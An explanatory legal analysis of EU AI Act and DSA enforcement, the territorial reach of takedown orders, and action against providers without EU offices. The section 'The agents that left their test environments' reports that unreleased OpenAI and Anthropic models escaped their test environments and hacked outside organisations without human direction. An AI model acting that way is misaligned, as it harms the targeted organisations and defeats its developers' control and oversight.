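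The Commission has been able to enforce model makers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to determine whether a provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ask for access through a programming interface or for the source code, and appoint outside experts.

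Before these powers took effect, the EU relied heavily on persuasion. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. That month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that from August providers would have to answer information requests and, where necessary, give access. Pisonero Hernández, a journalist at Agence Europe, reported her remarks and wrote that the AI Office had 140 people, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

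Sources disagree on whether the Commission can take a model off the market. The Next Web reported that the Commission can restrict access to the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot do so and that its strongest power is to impose fines. He added that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available online.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's promises binding. Under Article 101, a provider that fails to carry out a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The same maximum applies to refusing documents or access to the model, and to giving misleading information. The provider can reply to the Commission's preliminary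 findings before any fine is imposed, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, so the word "request" slightly understates the pressure to comply. But a company that would rather pay than withdraw its model can keep it online, and neither article gives the Commission a way to switch it off.

However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, gave the AI Office the powers of a product regulator over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. If such a system breaks the rules, the office can *order* the company to withdraw it from the market. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the company in the example. If there is no other effective way to deal with a serious risk, product regulators can require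 internet companies to restrict access to a website.

A chatbot is a system, so the AI Office could order a company to withdraw an unlawful chatbot from Europe, but it could only request that the company withdraw the model it sells to developers. Scannell's remark is therefore fair about models but too pessimistic about the products most people use.

Under the amendment, the AI Office's inspectors may enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal its offices, but only if the premises are "located in the Union". For a company with no presence in Europe, the office has to rely on demands and penalties sent from Brussels. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a US address does not put a laboratory beyond the regulator's reach. She is right about liability, but that does not guarantee that the EU can collect a fine. A company can also avoid the problem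 by keeping a product out of Europe altogether.

Some of the act's other duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so the firm in Bangalore has until December 2027 to meet them. Providers whose systems are already on the market by then will mostly have to comply only if they significantly change the design. Makers of general-purpose models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

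Since 2 December 2026, providers of older systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video have had to mark the results as artificial, a duty that already applied to newer systems. A ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on the same day.

### The agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern a kind of incident that the legislators do not seem to have foreseen. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had, without human direction, left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations. That day, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission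 was already in talks with both companies. The Commission's enforcement powers began two days later.

As a first formal step, the Commission sent questions in late August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Another incident, in which OpenAI's models had targeted a German website, came to light soon afterwards.

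OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in two speeches in October that the requests covered subjects including security (for example, whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU.

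On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not opened the investigations by 6 December, when that article appeared.

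The difficulty for the Commission is the research exemption. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. The models in the OpenAI case were unreleased and the company was testing them, so some lawyers argue that the act does not cover them.

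The exemption would protect a laboratory in Paris as much as one in San Francisco. But a laboratory abroad can also argue that an unreleased model on an American server is not on the EU market. The attack on the German website does not fit the rule about output well, even though an AI system's output had effects in Europe. The rule requires that someone "uses" the output, which suggests that they wanted it, and the website's owners did not want the attack.

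The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this exclusion may not apply to an agent that escapes and breaks into other people's computers. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial on a hospital ward better than an escape.

Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told MLex that the act should not create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. This is hard to dispute as policy, but judges would still have to find a basis for it in the text of the act.

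The Commission also suggested to MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Recital 97 gives this some support. It frees companies from the duties for models they use purely internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights, which suggests that other internal use might count. For example, a company that relied on an unreleased model to run its public chatbot's safety checks would already be using the model commercially. That is much closer to selling the model than testing it to find out what it can do.

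The Commission intends to judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, told MLex that this does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the act should be sufficient for frontier models but would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. In his view, the danger begins when the technology exists, not when a company releases it.

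A third answer starts from the models that the companies do release in Europe. When announcing an action plan on cybersecurity, the European Commission said that companies must evaluate advanced models and assess their safeguards before placing them on the EU market. If the exemption covered everything done before release, the Commission could not check whether a company had done this work properly. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems to be a similar argument.

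This is probably the Commission's strongest argument, at least for a model that is later offered in Europe. The Commission can then ask how the company assessed the model, and an escape during testing is obvious evidence. The argument helps little with a model that the company never releases. In that case, the Commission would have to rely on the wider reading of "market" or accept that the AI Act does not apply.

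### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI also has new duties under the DSA, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject, with results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition when it looks something up on the web and writes an answer, but fits it less well when someone asks it to do something like rewrite a cover letter.

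The extra duties begin in December 2026, four months after the Commission notifies the company. OpenAI must assess the risks that the service creates in the EU, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. For example, it might have to examine how ChatGPT answers a voter who asks where to vote, or a teenager who asks about extreme diets. The maximum fine is twice the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models.

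The DSA applies to the service that Europeans use, so the designation doesn't help the Commission regulate unreleased models. But it avoids some of the AI Act's uncertainties. A service large enough to be designated plainly has the substantial connection to the EU that the DSA requires, and it doesn't matter where OpenAI trained the model or when it first placed it on the market.

The designation has less effect on who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, because the AI Office was already responsible for it. OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. The office is also responsible for AI systems inside designated services. That rule matters more for a social network that adds a chatbot built on another company's model.

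The July amendment also coordinates the AI Act with the DSA. Officials assessing ChatGPT under the AI Act are supposed to start with OpenAI's DSA risk assessments and audits, and regulators must take account of any fines OpenAI has already received for the same conduct. But regulators may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. OpenAI could therefore have some say over whether its answers in a DSA investigation can be used against it under the AI Act.

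## Does an EU removal order apply in Europe or worldwide?

An order to remove online content usually applies only in Europe, and often only in the country that issued it. But EU law does not forbid worldwide orders and largely leaves the choice to national courts and regulators.

Whether EU law binds a provider and how far an order against that provider extends are separate questions. Google clearly must follow the GDPR because it has subsidiaries across the EU, but that alone doesn't mean a regulator in Paris can decide what Google shows to someone in Toronto.

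### Google and the French regulator

Since the *Google Spain* judgment of 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to drop certain links from the results for their name, which lawyers call de-referencing. The page stays online and can still appear in searches for other words. Google removed the links from its European sites, such as google.fr, but not from google.com, where a user in Paris could still find them.

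In 2015 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide. Google refused, as the journal article *Google v. CNIL* recounts, but later offered to hide the links from anyone whose IP address was in the complainant's country, whichever version they used. The CNIL thought a person's privacy should not depend on where the reader was, and in March 2016 it fined Google €100,000. Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

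In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés* (2019), the CJEU accepted part of the CNIL's argument. A link that people can see abroad may still harm someone in France, and the court thought this would justify EU legislators in requiring worldwide removal. But the legislators had not done so. In the GDPR, they balanced privacy against the public's interest in information only for the EU, and many other countries strike a different balance or do not recognise a right to de-referencing.

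Google had to remove links from the versions of its search engine for all the member states, but not from every version in the world. According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019), it also had to discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through its other versions.

The judges added that EU law does not currently require worldwide removal but "also does not prohibit such a practice", according to IPPT's case summary, *Google v CNIL* (2019). A national authority can weigh the two interests by its own country's standards and order worldwide removal "where appropriate". European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) argues that this appears to cancel out Google's win. 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, points out that member states could take different approaches.

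The CJEU had left member states free to let their regulators order removal outside the EU, but no French law gave the CNIL that power. The Conseil d'État therefore annulled the CNIL's fine in March 2020. In any case, the CNIL had not weighed the competing interests.

### An insult in Austria

Nine days after the Google judgment, the CJEU decided a case about an insult on Facebook. In 2016 a user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' policy on refugees and called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party in parliament, a "corrupt oaf" and a traitor. She asked Facebook to delete the comment, and it refused.

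The Austrian courts found that the comment damaged her reputation and suggested unlawful conduct without evidence, according to SVW's *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*, a law firm's note. After a Vienna court ordered Facebook to act, the company disabled access to the material in Austria, according to Stones Law's *National courts can order worldwide takedown says CJEU in case against Facebook*. This did not address access in other countries or copies that other users might post.

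An EU directive from 2000 forbids governments from making hosting companies monitor everything their users post. The CJEU held that a court can still order a company to remove identical copies of an unlawful comment. The order can also cover reworded versions if the message is essentially the same and the company can find them without making its own legal assessment.

The directive sets no territorial limit on such orders. The CJEU's press release *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019) therefore says that they may have worldwide effect "within the framework of the relevant international law". The judges did not explain what international law requires here. This is a large gap because no general treaty determines whose defamation law should govern a Facebook comment.

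The two judgments are compatible because they answer different questions. The French court had asked whether EU law *requires* worldwide removal, and the Austrian court whether EU law *prevents* it. The answer to both was no, so whether an order can apply worldwide depends on national law, as the Conseil d'État later showed.

The cases also differ because de-referencing often concerns accurate, lawful pages, whereas an Austrian court had found the Facebook comment unlawful. That makes worldwide removal only slightly easier to defend in the Facebook case, because the First Amendment generally protects Americans who call their politicians corrupt. The European Commission said that the Facebook ruling applied only to court orders and did not cover users' own complaints, according to Business Insurance's *Facebook can be forced to remove content worldwide after EU court ruling*.

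### What the DSA adds

The DSA now sets conditions for national removal orders, but the power to issue them still comes from other laws, such as Austria's law on defamation. Under Article 9, an authority that orders a provider to act against illegal content must give its reasons, identify the exact item, and limit the order's territory to what is "strictly necessary to achieve its objective". The provider must then tell the authority whether and when it acted.

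Under Recital 36, an order should in principle have effect only in the member state that issues it, with two exceptions. The first is for content that is illegal under EU law itself, where there is a good case for covering the whole EU. The second is for cases where the authority considers that the rights at stake require a wider territory. The authority must then respect international law and take account of comity, the courtesy that states show to each other's laws.

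Suppose a member of a commercial tractor forum in Ohio falsely writes that a repair shop in Lyon sells stolen parts. A French court could order the forum to hide the post from visitors in France. If a third of the shop's customers came from Belgium, the court could reasonably include Belgium. A worldwide order, which would also hide the post from readers in Nebraska, would be much harder to justify.

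The DSA makes local orders the norm but does not rule out worldwide ones. The second exception leaves room for orders like the one in the Austrian case, and the authority that wants the wider order decides whether it is necessary. A provider can challenge the order in the courts of that authority's country.

Article 10 covers orders to hand over information about particular users. It has no similar territorial limit, but an authority can demand only information that the provider has already collected to run its service and that is within its control. If the shop in Lyon wanted to know who had written the post, a French court with the necessary power under French law could ask the forum for the member's details, even though the data is stored on a server in Ohio.

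### Anne Frank's manuscripts

A local order is useful only if the provider can keep people in that place from seeing the material. Geo-blocking by IP address usually does this, but visitors can bypass it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a server in another country. If VPNs made geo-blocking ineffective, authorities would have a good reason to demand removal everywhere.

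The CJEU considered this problem in July 2026, in a dispute about Anne Frank's diary. The Anne Frank Fonds, a foundation set up by her father, owns the copyright in her writings. The copyright has expired in Belgium and several other member states, but parts of the manuscripts remain protected in the Netherlands until 2037 because they were first published in 1986 and Dutch law preserved an older, longer term for such works.

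In September 2021, two scholarly bodies and a separate foundation, which maintains the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam, published the manuscripts online in a free Dutch-language edition. One of the scholarly bodies, registered in Belgium, owned the web address. The site blocked visitors with Dutch IP addresses. Visitors from countries where the copyright had expired had to click a green box to declare where they were.

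The Fonds sued because anyone in the Netherlands with a VPN could still read the manuscripts. The Dutch courts ruled against it twice because they thought the publishers had made reasonable efforts to keep Dutch readers out. The Dutch Supreme Court noted that if the possibility of using a VPN were enough for an infringement, it would be practically impossible to publish a work online against the owner's wishes while even one member state still protected it. It also noted that ignoring VPNs might leave the owner unable to enforce its rights in the one country where it still had them.

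Wolters Kluwer's *VPNs, Copyright Territoriality, and Why Borders Still Matter Online* summarises the January 2026 opinion of Athanasios Rantos, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU on the case. Rantos thought that a publisher could infringe copyright in a country without aiming its website there, but could avoid this with an effective geo-block. A block would not be enough if it was merely symbolic or if the publisher knew it to be ineffective. Publishers would also have to keep up with new ways of getting round their blocks.

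The CJEU's *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026) reached the same result. The judges held that a publisher in this position must use technical measures that are "effective" but need not be perfect. A court should consider what each measure costs, how easily people can get round it, and how much it hinders lawful readers. A geo-block can pass this test if it is "state of the art". The publisher has then not made the work available to the public in the blocked country, even if some people there use VPNs.

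The judges were concerned that passwords or library terminals, which might have kept out more Dutch readers, would also have taken free access away from people entitled to it, such as readers in Belgium. Treating a block as ineffective whenever a VPN can get around it would give the Dutch copyright "excessive territorial scope". If a block is ineffective, the publisher is responsible for the infringement, not the VPN company.

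The green box did not count as an effective measure, since it depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. (Two of the three experts in the Yahoo case had proposed much the same thing.)

The CJEU left it to the Dutch Supreme Court to decide whether the Anne Frank site's block is state of the art, a phrase the judgment does not define. Commercial databases list many of the IP addresses that VPN companies use, and a website can refuse those too, but it is unclear whether a publisher now has to.

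Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention* notes that the judges avoided ruling on whether a publisher must target a country. They asked instead whether technical measures had excluded people in that country, a test that national courts may find easier to apply.

The judgment is about copyright, so it does not settle what courts can demand in privacy or defamation cases. But the concern about Belgian readers applies there too, because worldwide removal also takes material away from people whose law allows them to see it. The earlier Google judgment also supported geographic limits, since it required measures that at least "seriously discourage" access, a standard that 5RB thought geo-blocking could meet despite VPNs.

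The harm from a geo-block that some people can get around depends on the material, though. A few hundred Dutch readers with VPNs do the Fonds very little harm. If the material is an intimate video, a single colleague of the person shown can do serious damage by using a VPN to watch it, and a court would have a much better reason to order its removal everywhere.

### Do European rules change what Americans may post?

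The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives argues that territorial limits mean little in practice. In two reports, *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), its staff contend that the DSA restricts what Americans can say because large platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. A similar complaint led the United States to sanction Europeans over alleged censorship.

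The DSA can affect users outside Europe through a platform's general rules, without any order to remove a particular post. A very large platform can meet its duty to reduce risks under Article 35 by changing its terms and conditions. If it has only one set of terms, a change made for Europe also applies in the United States.

The committee demanded documents from ten technology companies, and its best evidence comes from TikTok. In 2023 TikTok began revising its Community Guidelines, which apply to everything on the service. According to an internal document, the "primary motivation" was "to achieve compliance with the Digital Services Act". The new rules, which took effect in 2024, covered "media presented out of context" and "marginalizing speech", including coded statements that "normalize inequitable treatment".

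A company's own internal explanation of what it did is hard to dismiss. But the committee calls the change worldwide censorship, which is too strong for one category. TikTok made "marginalizing speech" ineligible for its For You feed, where most users discover videos, but people could still post it. Exclusion from the feed still meant a real loss of audience. In its account of TikTok, the committee does not say how many American videos were affected.

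The evidence about other companies is weaker. Microsoft told the Commission that it had considered changing the terms of its search engine, Bing, and the committee says only that it "may" have changed them. YouTube reported that its new restrictions on content about elections and firearms were in line with its commitments under an EU code on disinformation. That shows that the changes suited the Commission, but not that YouTube made them for that reason. YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote to the committee about the risk the DSA "may pose" to free expression inside and outside the EU.

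Some of the documents concern American content. In late 2022 the Commission pressed platforms for a written response about an American documentary on vaccines, and YouTube answered that it had removed the film for breaking its rules. YouTube applies such removals worldwide. In May 2024, when TikTok asked whether a meeting with Commission vice-president Věra Jourová would cover European or American election preparations, her staff answered "both". These exchanges are awkward for the Commission, which maintains that the DSA applies only in Europe. However, YouTube removed the film before the DSA's duties for large platforms began, when the disinformation code was officially voluntary.

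The first report also illustrates the DSA with a French police request about an American account's post on immigration. But the police sent that request to X in June 2023, more than two months before the DSA applied to the company.

In the second report, the committee says the Commission recommended "continuous review of [global] community guidelines" at a workshop in 2025. The committee added the word "global" in brackets. The Commission may well have known that the guidelines were global, but the quotation does not show that it asked for a worldwide change.

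Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly dismissed the second report's accusations as "pure nonsense" (Free Malaysia Today, *EU rejects ‘nonsense’ censorship charge from Trump allies*, 2026). He also told Euronews (2026) that Meta had made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and that almost 30% were reversed, which he credited to the DSA. This is a fair point about users in Europe, who can challenge removals under the law, but it does not answer the complaint about the effect on Americans.

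The House Judiciary Committee's Democrats replied to the first report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, which compares the DSA to American laws that require companies to remove child sexual abuse material and pirated works. The comparison fits the DSA's rules on illegal content, but it fits the duty to reduce risks less well because those risks can come from lawful posts.

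The second report calls the spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012 and developed it in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that the EU can set standards for the world just by regulating its own market, if five conditions hold. The market must be too large for companies to give up. The EU must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. It must also have the will to make them strict. Companies must be unable to escape the rules by moving, which is why rules tied to where customers live work well. Lastly, running a separate version for Europe must be impossible or not worth the money.

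When the conditions hold, a company follows the strictest major rulebook everywhere, even without an order from the EU, because that is cheaper than following several. This helps the committee explain how a law limited to Europe could affect Americans. But the company makes the final choice for commercial reasons and can change it if the costs change.

The committee says that platforms have no such choice, because separate rules for each country would require them to track users' locations, fail against VPNs, and cost too much. The first two arguments are overstated. An IP address gives a rough location without precise tracking, and Facebook hid one comment in Austria alone. After the Anne Frank judgment, it would be odd for an EU regulator to insist that every local block withstand VPNs.

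Cost is a better argument for expecting platforms to apply European rules worldwide. A platform can easily hide one post in one country, but training moderators and software on dozens of different definitions of hate speech is expensive. Still, a large company can afford to keep two sets of rules, one for Europe and one for elsewhere, if it wants to. In January 2025, for example, Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States while keeping it in Europe. A year later, TikTok's American operations moved to majority-American ownership, which should make separate rules there easier too. A small platform has less money for this, and may prefer to adopt the European rules everywhere or block users in Europe.

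## What can regulators do to a provider with no office in Europe?

Regulators can fine a provider that has no office in Europe, but they often have no way to collect the money. In practice, they mostly have power over people and companies within their reach, such as the provider's EU representative, the internet companies and app stores that connect it to its users, and executives who travel.

The *Lotus* rule against acting on another state's territory applies to inspectors as well as police officers. In *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, a study for the European Data Protection Board, Kastlová (2024) explains that data protection authorities are part of the state and so need a foreign government's consent to investigate in its country. The company's consent is not enough. If the owner of the tractor forum in Ohio invited Dutch inspectors to look through its servers there,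 they would still need permission from the American authorities.

Enforcement is much easier if the provider has property in the EU, such as a bank account in Frankfurt, because an authority can seek to seize it under local law.

### Appointing someone in Europe

Article 27 of the GDPR and Article 13 of the DSA require a provider with no establishment in the EU to appoint a representative there once the law applies to it. The GDPR exempts occasional processing that poses little risk, but the commercial version of the tractor forum would not qualify because it handles its members' data every day. Its owner would probably pay a specialist firm to act as its representative.

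Regulators send their letters to the representative, but the two laws differ on whether they can also fine it. Under recital 80 of the GDPR, a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company breaks the rules. In its draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board took this to mean that authorities could fine representatives just as they fine companies. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's note *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR, says EDPB* points out that this would have deterred many firms from acting as representatives and led others to ask their clients for large indemnities.

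The Board changed its mind in the final guidelines of November 2019. It now thinks that the GDPR creates no "substitutive liability", so authorities cannot fine a representative for the company's breaches. According to Bird & Bird's *EDPB Publishes Finalised Guidelines on Territorial Scope*, the representative is liable only for its own duties under Articles 30 and 58(1), which are to keep a record of the company's data processing and to give authorities the information they demand.

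The British High Court reached the same view in 2021, when a man named Rondón sued the representative of an American company that had compiled a profile of him. He relied on recital 80. Bird & Bird's *Interpretation of Art 27 representative liability under the EU GDPR* quotes the judge's answer that legislators who wanted representatives to be liable would have written this more clearly into the law.

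In Spain, however, data protection law can make a representative jointly liable with the company, according to EDPO's *GDPR and UK GDPR Representative Liability*. (EDPO sells representative services, so it has a commercial interest in the question.) A company with users in several member states can avoid this risk by appointing a representative in one other than Spain, since the GDPR requires a representative in only one of them.

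The DSA is stricter because Article 13(3) requires that the representative, as well as the provider, can be held liable for breaches of the regulation (Council of the EU, 2022). The provider must also give its representative enough powers and resources to comply with regulators' decisions.

This way of collecting fines inside Europe has weaknesses. The DSA's largest fines are for providers, and the articles that set them do not mention representatives, so how much a representative might have to pay depends largely on national law. What regulators can collect also depends on what the representative owns, since a two-person firm in Dublin cannot pay a fine of €5 million even if it is liable.

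### One regulator or twenty-seven

A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority under the GDPR, even if it appoints a representative. Each national authority can act on its own territory under Article 55, so several fined Clearview AI separately. The authorities duplicate one another's work, and if a company ignores them all and they cannot collect their fines, each additional fine puts little extra pressure on it.

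The DSA gives providers a better reason to appoint a representative. If a provider has one, only the member state where the representative is based supervises the provider, apart from the Commission's powers over very large platforms. Telegram, a messaging service run from Dubai, chose a representative in Brussels, so the Belgian regulator is responsible for it. According to the Law Library of Congress, that regulator's powers include inspecting private homes under certain conditions, but such powers are of little use against an office in Dubai.

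If the provider does not appoint a representative, every member state can act against it under Article 56(7). A Digital Services Coordinator that intends to act must notify the others, which then may not start proceedings for the same infringement. The provider therefore faces 27 possible regulators but should face only one for each infringement. Unlike a provider that appoints a representative, it cannot choose which one.

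Failing to appoint a representative is itself an offence. Danish law, for instance, lists it among the DSA breaches that can lead to a fine. But a provider that ignores this duty may well ignore the fine too.

### Locatefamily.com

That seems to have happened with Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses and phone numbers, supposedly to help users find lost friends and relatives. Many of the people listed had never signed up and did not know they were on it. The Dutch authority received many complaints and found that the site had not complied with requests to erase data, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Company 525,000 EUR for Failure to Designate EU Representative*.

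The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 on 10 December 2020 for having no representative in the EU, and announced the decision the following May. Its press release, *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), explained that people had trouble getting their data deleted because the site had nobody in the EU to deal with them. A missing representative is also a very easy breach to prove.

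The authority gave the site until 18 March 2021 to appoint an EU representative. After that, the site would owe another €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021). If the site did nothing, it would reach that limit in June 2021 and owe €645,000 in total, including the original €525,000 fine.

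The authority had used the same approach against WhatsApp in 2014, under the law that preceded the GDPR. Before that fine became final, WhatsApp set up an establishment in Ireland. WhatsApp had a large and growing business in Europe to protect, while Locatefamily.com had no visible reason to comply with a Dutch regulator.

The site apparently did not pay. In November 2023, almost three years after the decision, the Dutch authority was still asking what legal options it had "to collect the fine she imposed", according to the terms of reference for Kastlová's study. The site's location was also uncertain. Kastlová treats it as an American company, but Doyle Clayton's *Failure to appoint an EU representative results in €525,000 fine*, a British law firm's note, describes its location as unclear. Without knowing where a company is based, an authority cannot tell which foreign court or regulator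 to approach.

Kastlová criticises the legislators for leaving data protection authorities to work out which of the GDPR's rules they can enforce abroad. She quotes Christopher Kuner, an expert on international data protection law, who thinks the regulation's reach over foreign companies mainly serves to warn them that misusing Europeans' data has legal consequences. Dan Svantesson, another legal scholar, calls this kind of law "bark jurisdiction". Both accept that rules nobody can enforce may still matter because companies care about their reputations. This is plausible for a bank or a software company, but less so for a website that publishes strangers' phone numbers.

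### When a regulator can have a service blocked

If a provider will not cooperate, a regulator can try to block access to the service in the regulator's own country. This requires the cooperation of internet providers, which have local offices and licences to protect.

The DSA allows regulators to seek a temporary restriction on access to a service only as a last resort. Under Article 51(3), a Digital Services Coordinator must first have used all its other powers under that article without ending the infringement. The infringement must also be causing serious harm that no other power under EU or national law could prevent. The coordinator can then require the provider's management to adopt a plan for ending the infringement. If management doesn't adopt a plan or the plan fails, and the infringement also involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the coordinator can ask a court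 to order the restriction.

Before going to court, the coordinator must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The provider, the internet companies that would have to carry out the block, and anyone else with a legitimate interest can take part in the court proceedings. The block lasts four weeks. The court can let the coordinator extend it four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions that the court sets. Before each extension, the coordinator must check that the provider still has not acted and that the block does not unduly restrict access to lawful information. It must consider how many people the block affects and whether they have good alternatives.

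Article 82 lets the European Commission start this process against a very large platform or search engine after exhausting its own powers and inviting comments for at least 14 working days. The Commission cannot go to court itself, so it must ask the "Digital Services Coordinator of establishment" to do so. The DSA defines this as the coordinator in the country of the provider's main establishment or of its representative. If a very large platform had neither, the Commission would have nobody to ask under the wording of Article 82. Any national coordinator could probably still act by itself, because all of them are competent when there is no representative.

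Each member state also needs court procedures for such orders. Ireland's matter most because of the technology companies based there. The Law Reform Commission's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024) contains the Irish provision on access blocking orders, which applies when a provider has failed to comply with a notice to end an infringement and the infringement is continuing. In this law, "the Commission" means Ireland's media regulator, not the European Commission. An Irish court can give orders to internet companies in Ireland, but Article 51 has no mechanism for extending a block to the other 26 member states.

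The threshold is high because a block affects everything on a service, lawful or not. Suppose some members of the tractor forum used it to sell stolen engines, and the owner refused to stop them. A block would also cut people in the EU off from thousands of posts about gearboxes. A court could not order a block under the DSA, because selling stolen engines does not normally threaten anyone's life or safety. It might be able to if members were using the forum to plan arson attacks on farms.

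Politicians sometimes describe the power as broader than it is. After riots in France in the summer of 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, suggested that authorities could ban platforms that failed to immediately delete calls to revolt. The riots lasted about a week, which is shorter than the minimum period a coordinator must allow for comments before going to court.

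The DSA's high threshold for blocking is not a general limit in Europe. National laws on subjects such as copyright and gambling often set a much lower threshold, and product regulators have some powers to restrict access under the AI Act.

### How blocking works, and what else it blocks

An internet provider can block a site by its domain name or by its IP address. When someone types a name such as "example.com" into a browser, the computer asks a server called a resolver for the matching IP address. Most people use a resolver run by their internet provider. To block the name, the provider sets the resolver to give no answer or to send the visitor to a page explaining the block.

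DNS blocking is cheap and fairly precise, but easy to get around. A user can switch to a resolver run by another company, such as Google or Cloudflare, in a minute or two, and the site can register a new domain name. The block is also sometimes too broad, because it covers every page under the name. A regulator cannot use it to block a single video on a large platform.

Internet providers block an IP address by programming their equipment to discard traffic to and from it. Users can't get around this by changing resolvers, but they usually can with a VPN. The site can also move to a new address. Many unrelated sites often share one address, so the block can cut them off too.

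Address sharing is especially common among customers of companies like Cloudflare, an American firm that routes traffic to websites through its own network to speed the sites up and protect them from attacks. Visitors connect to Cloudflare's address instead of the website's own server. If 300 sites share an address with one pirate site, blocking the address can cut off all 300. Their owners may not know why, since their own servers are working normally.

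Internet providers can't easily avoid these mistakes by looking for the offending page. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so the provider can usually see which site a customer is visiting but not which page.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

Regulators can often reach app stores, web hosts and payment companies more easily than the provider itself. Under Article 51 of the DSA, a coordinator can demand information from any business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, and can fine businesses that refuse. For example, an advertising company in Hamburg might have to reveal who receives the money it pays to a foreign website. Removing a service from an app store is harder, as regulators found with DeepSeek.

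DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, became famous in January 2025 when its free chatbot topped app store rankings. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the app what personal data they collected, where they stored it, and whether they had used it to train their models. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly insufficient and, on 30 January, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

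The companies' argument was weak, because the GDPR can apply to a company without an office in Italy and their app had been available in Italian app stores. But the Garante could not access their servers in China to check whether the companies had obeyed.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, and it was not clear who had withdrawn it. Its removal stopped new downloads but left the app on phones that already had it. The order also did not affect DeepSeek's open models, which anyone can run on their own computer without sending data to China.

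The companies were more cooperative with Italy's competition authority, which began investigating in June 2025 whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after the companies promised better warnings. Changing a warning is much cheaper than moving a chatbot's data storage, so this does not prove that the companies had accepted the Garante's view of the GDPR.

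Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to act against DeepSeek through the app stores. She objected that the company was sending German users' data to China without showing that it would be protected there to European standards. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to make the transfers lawful, stop them, or withdraw its app from German stores. It did none of these, so on 27 June she notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the DSA that the app was illegal content.

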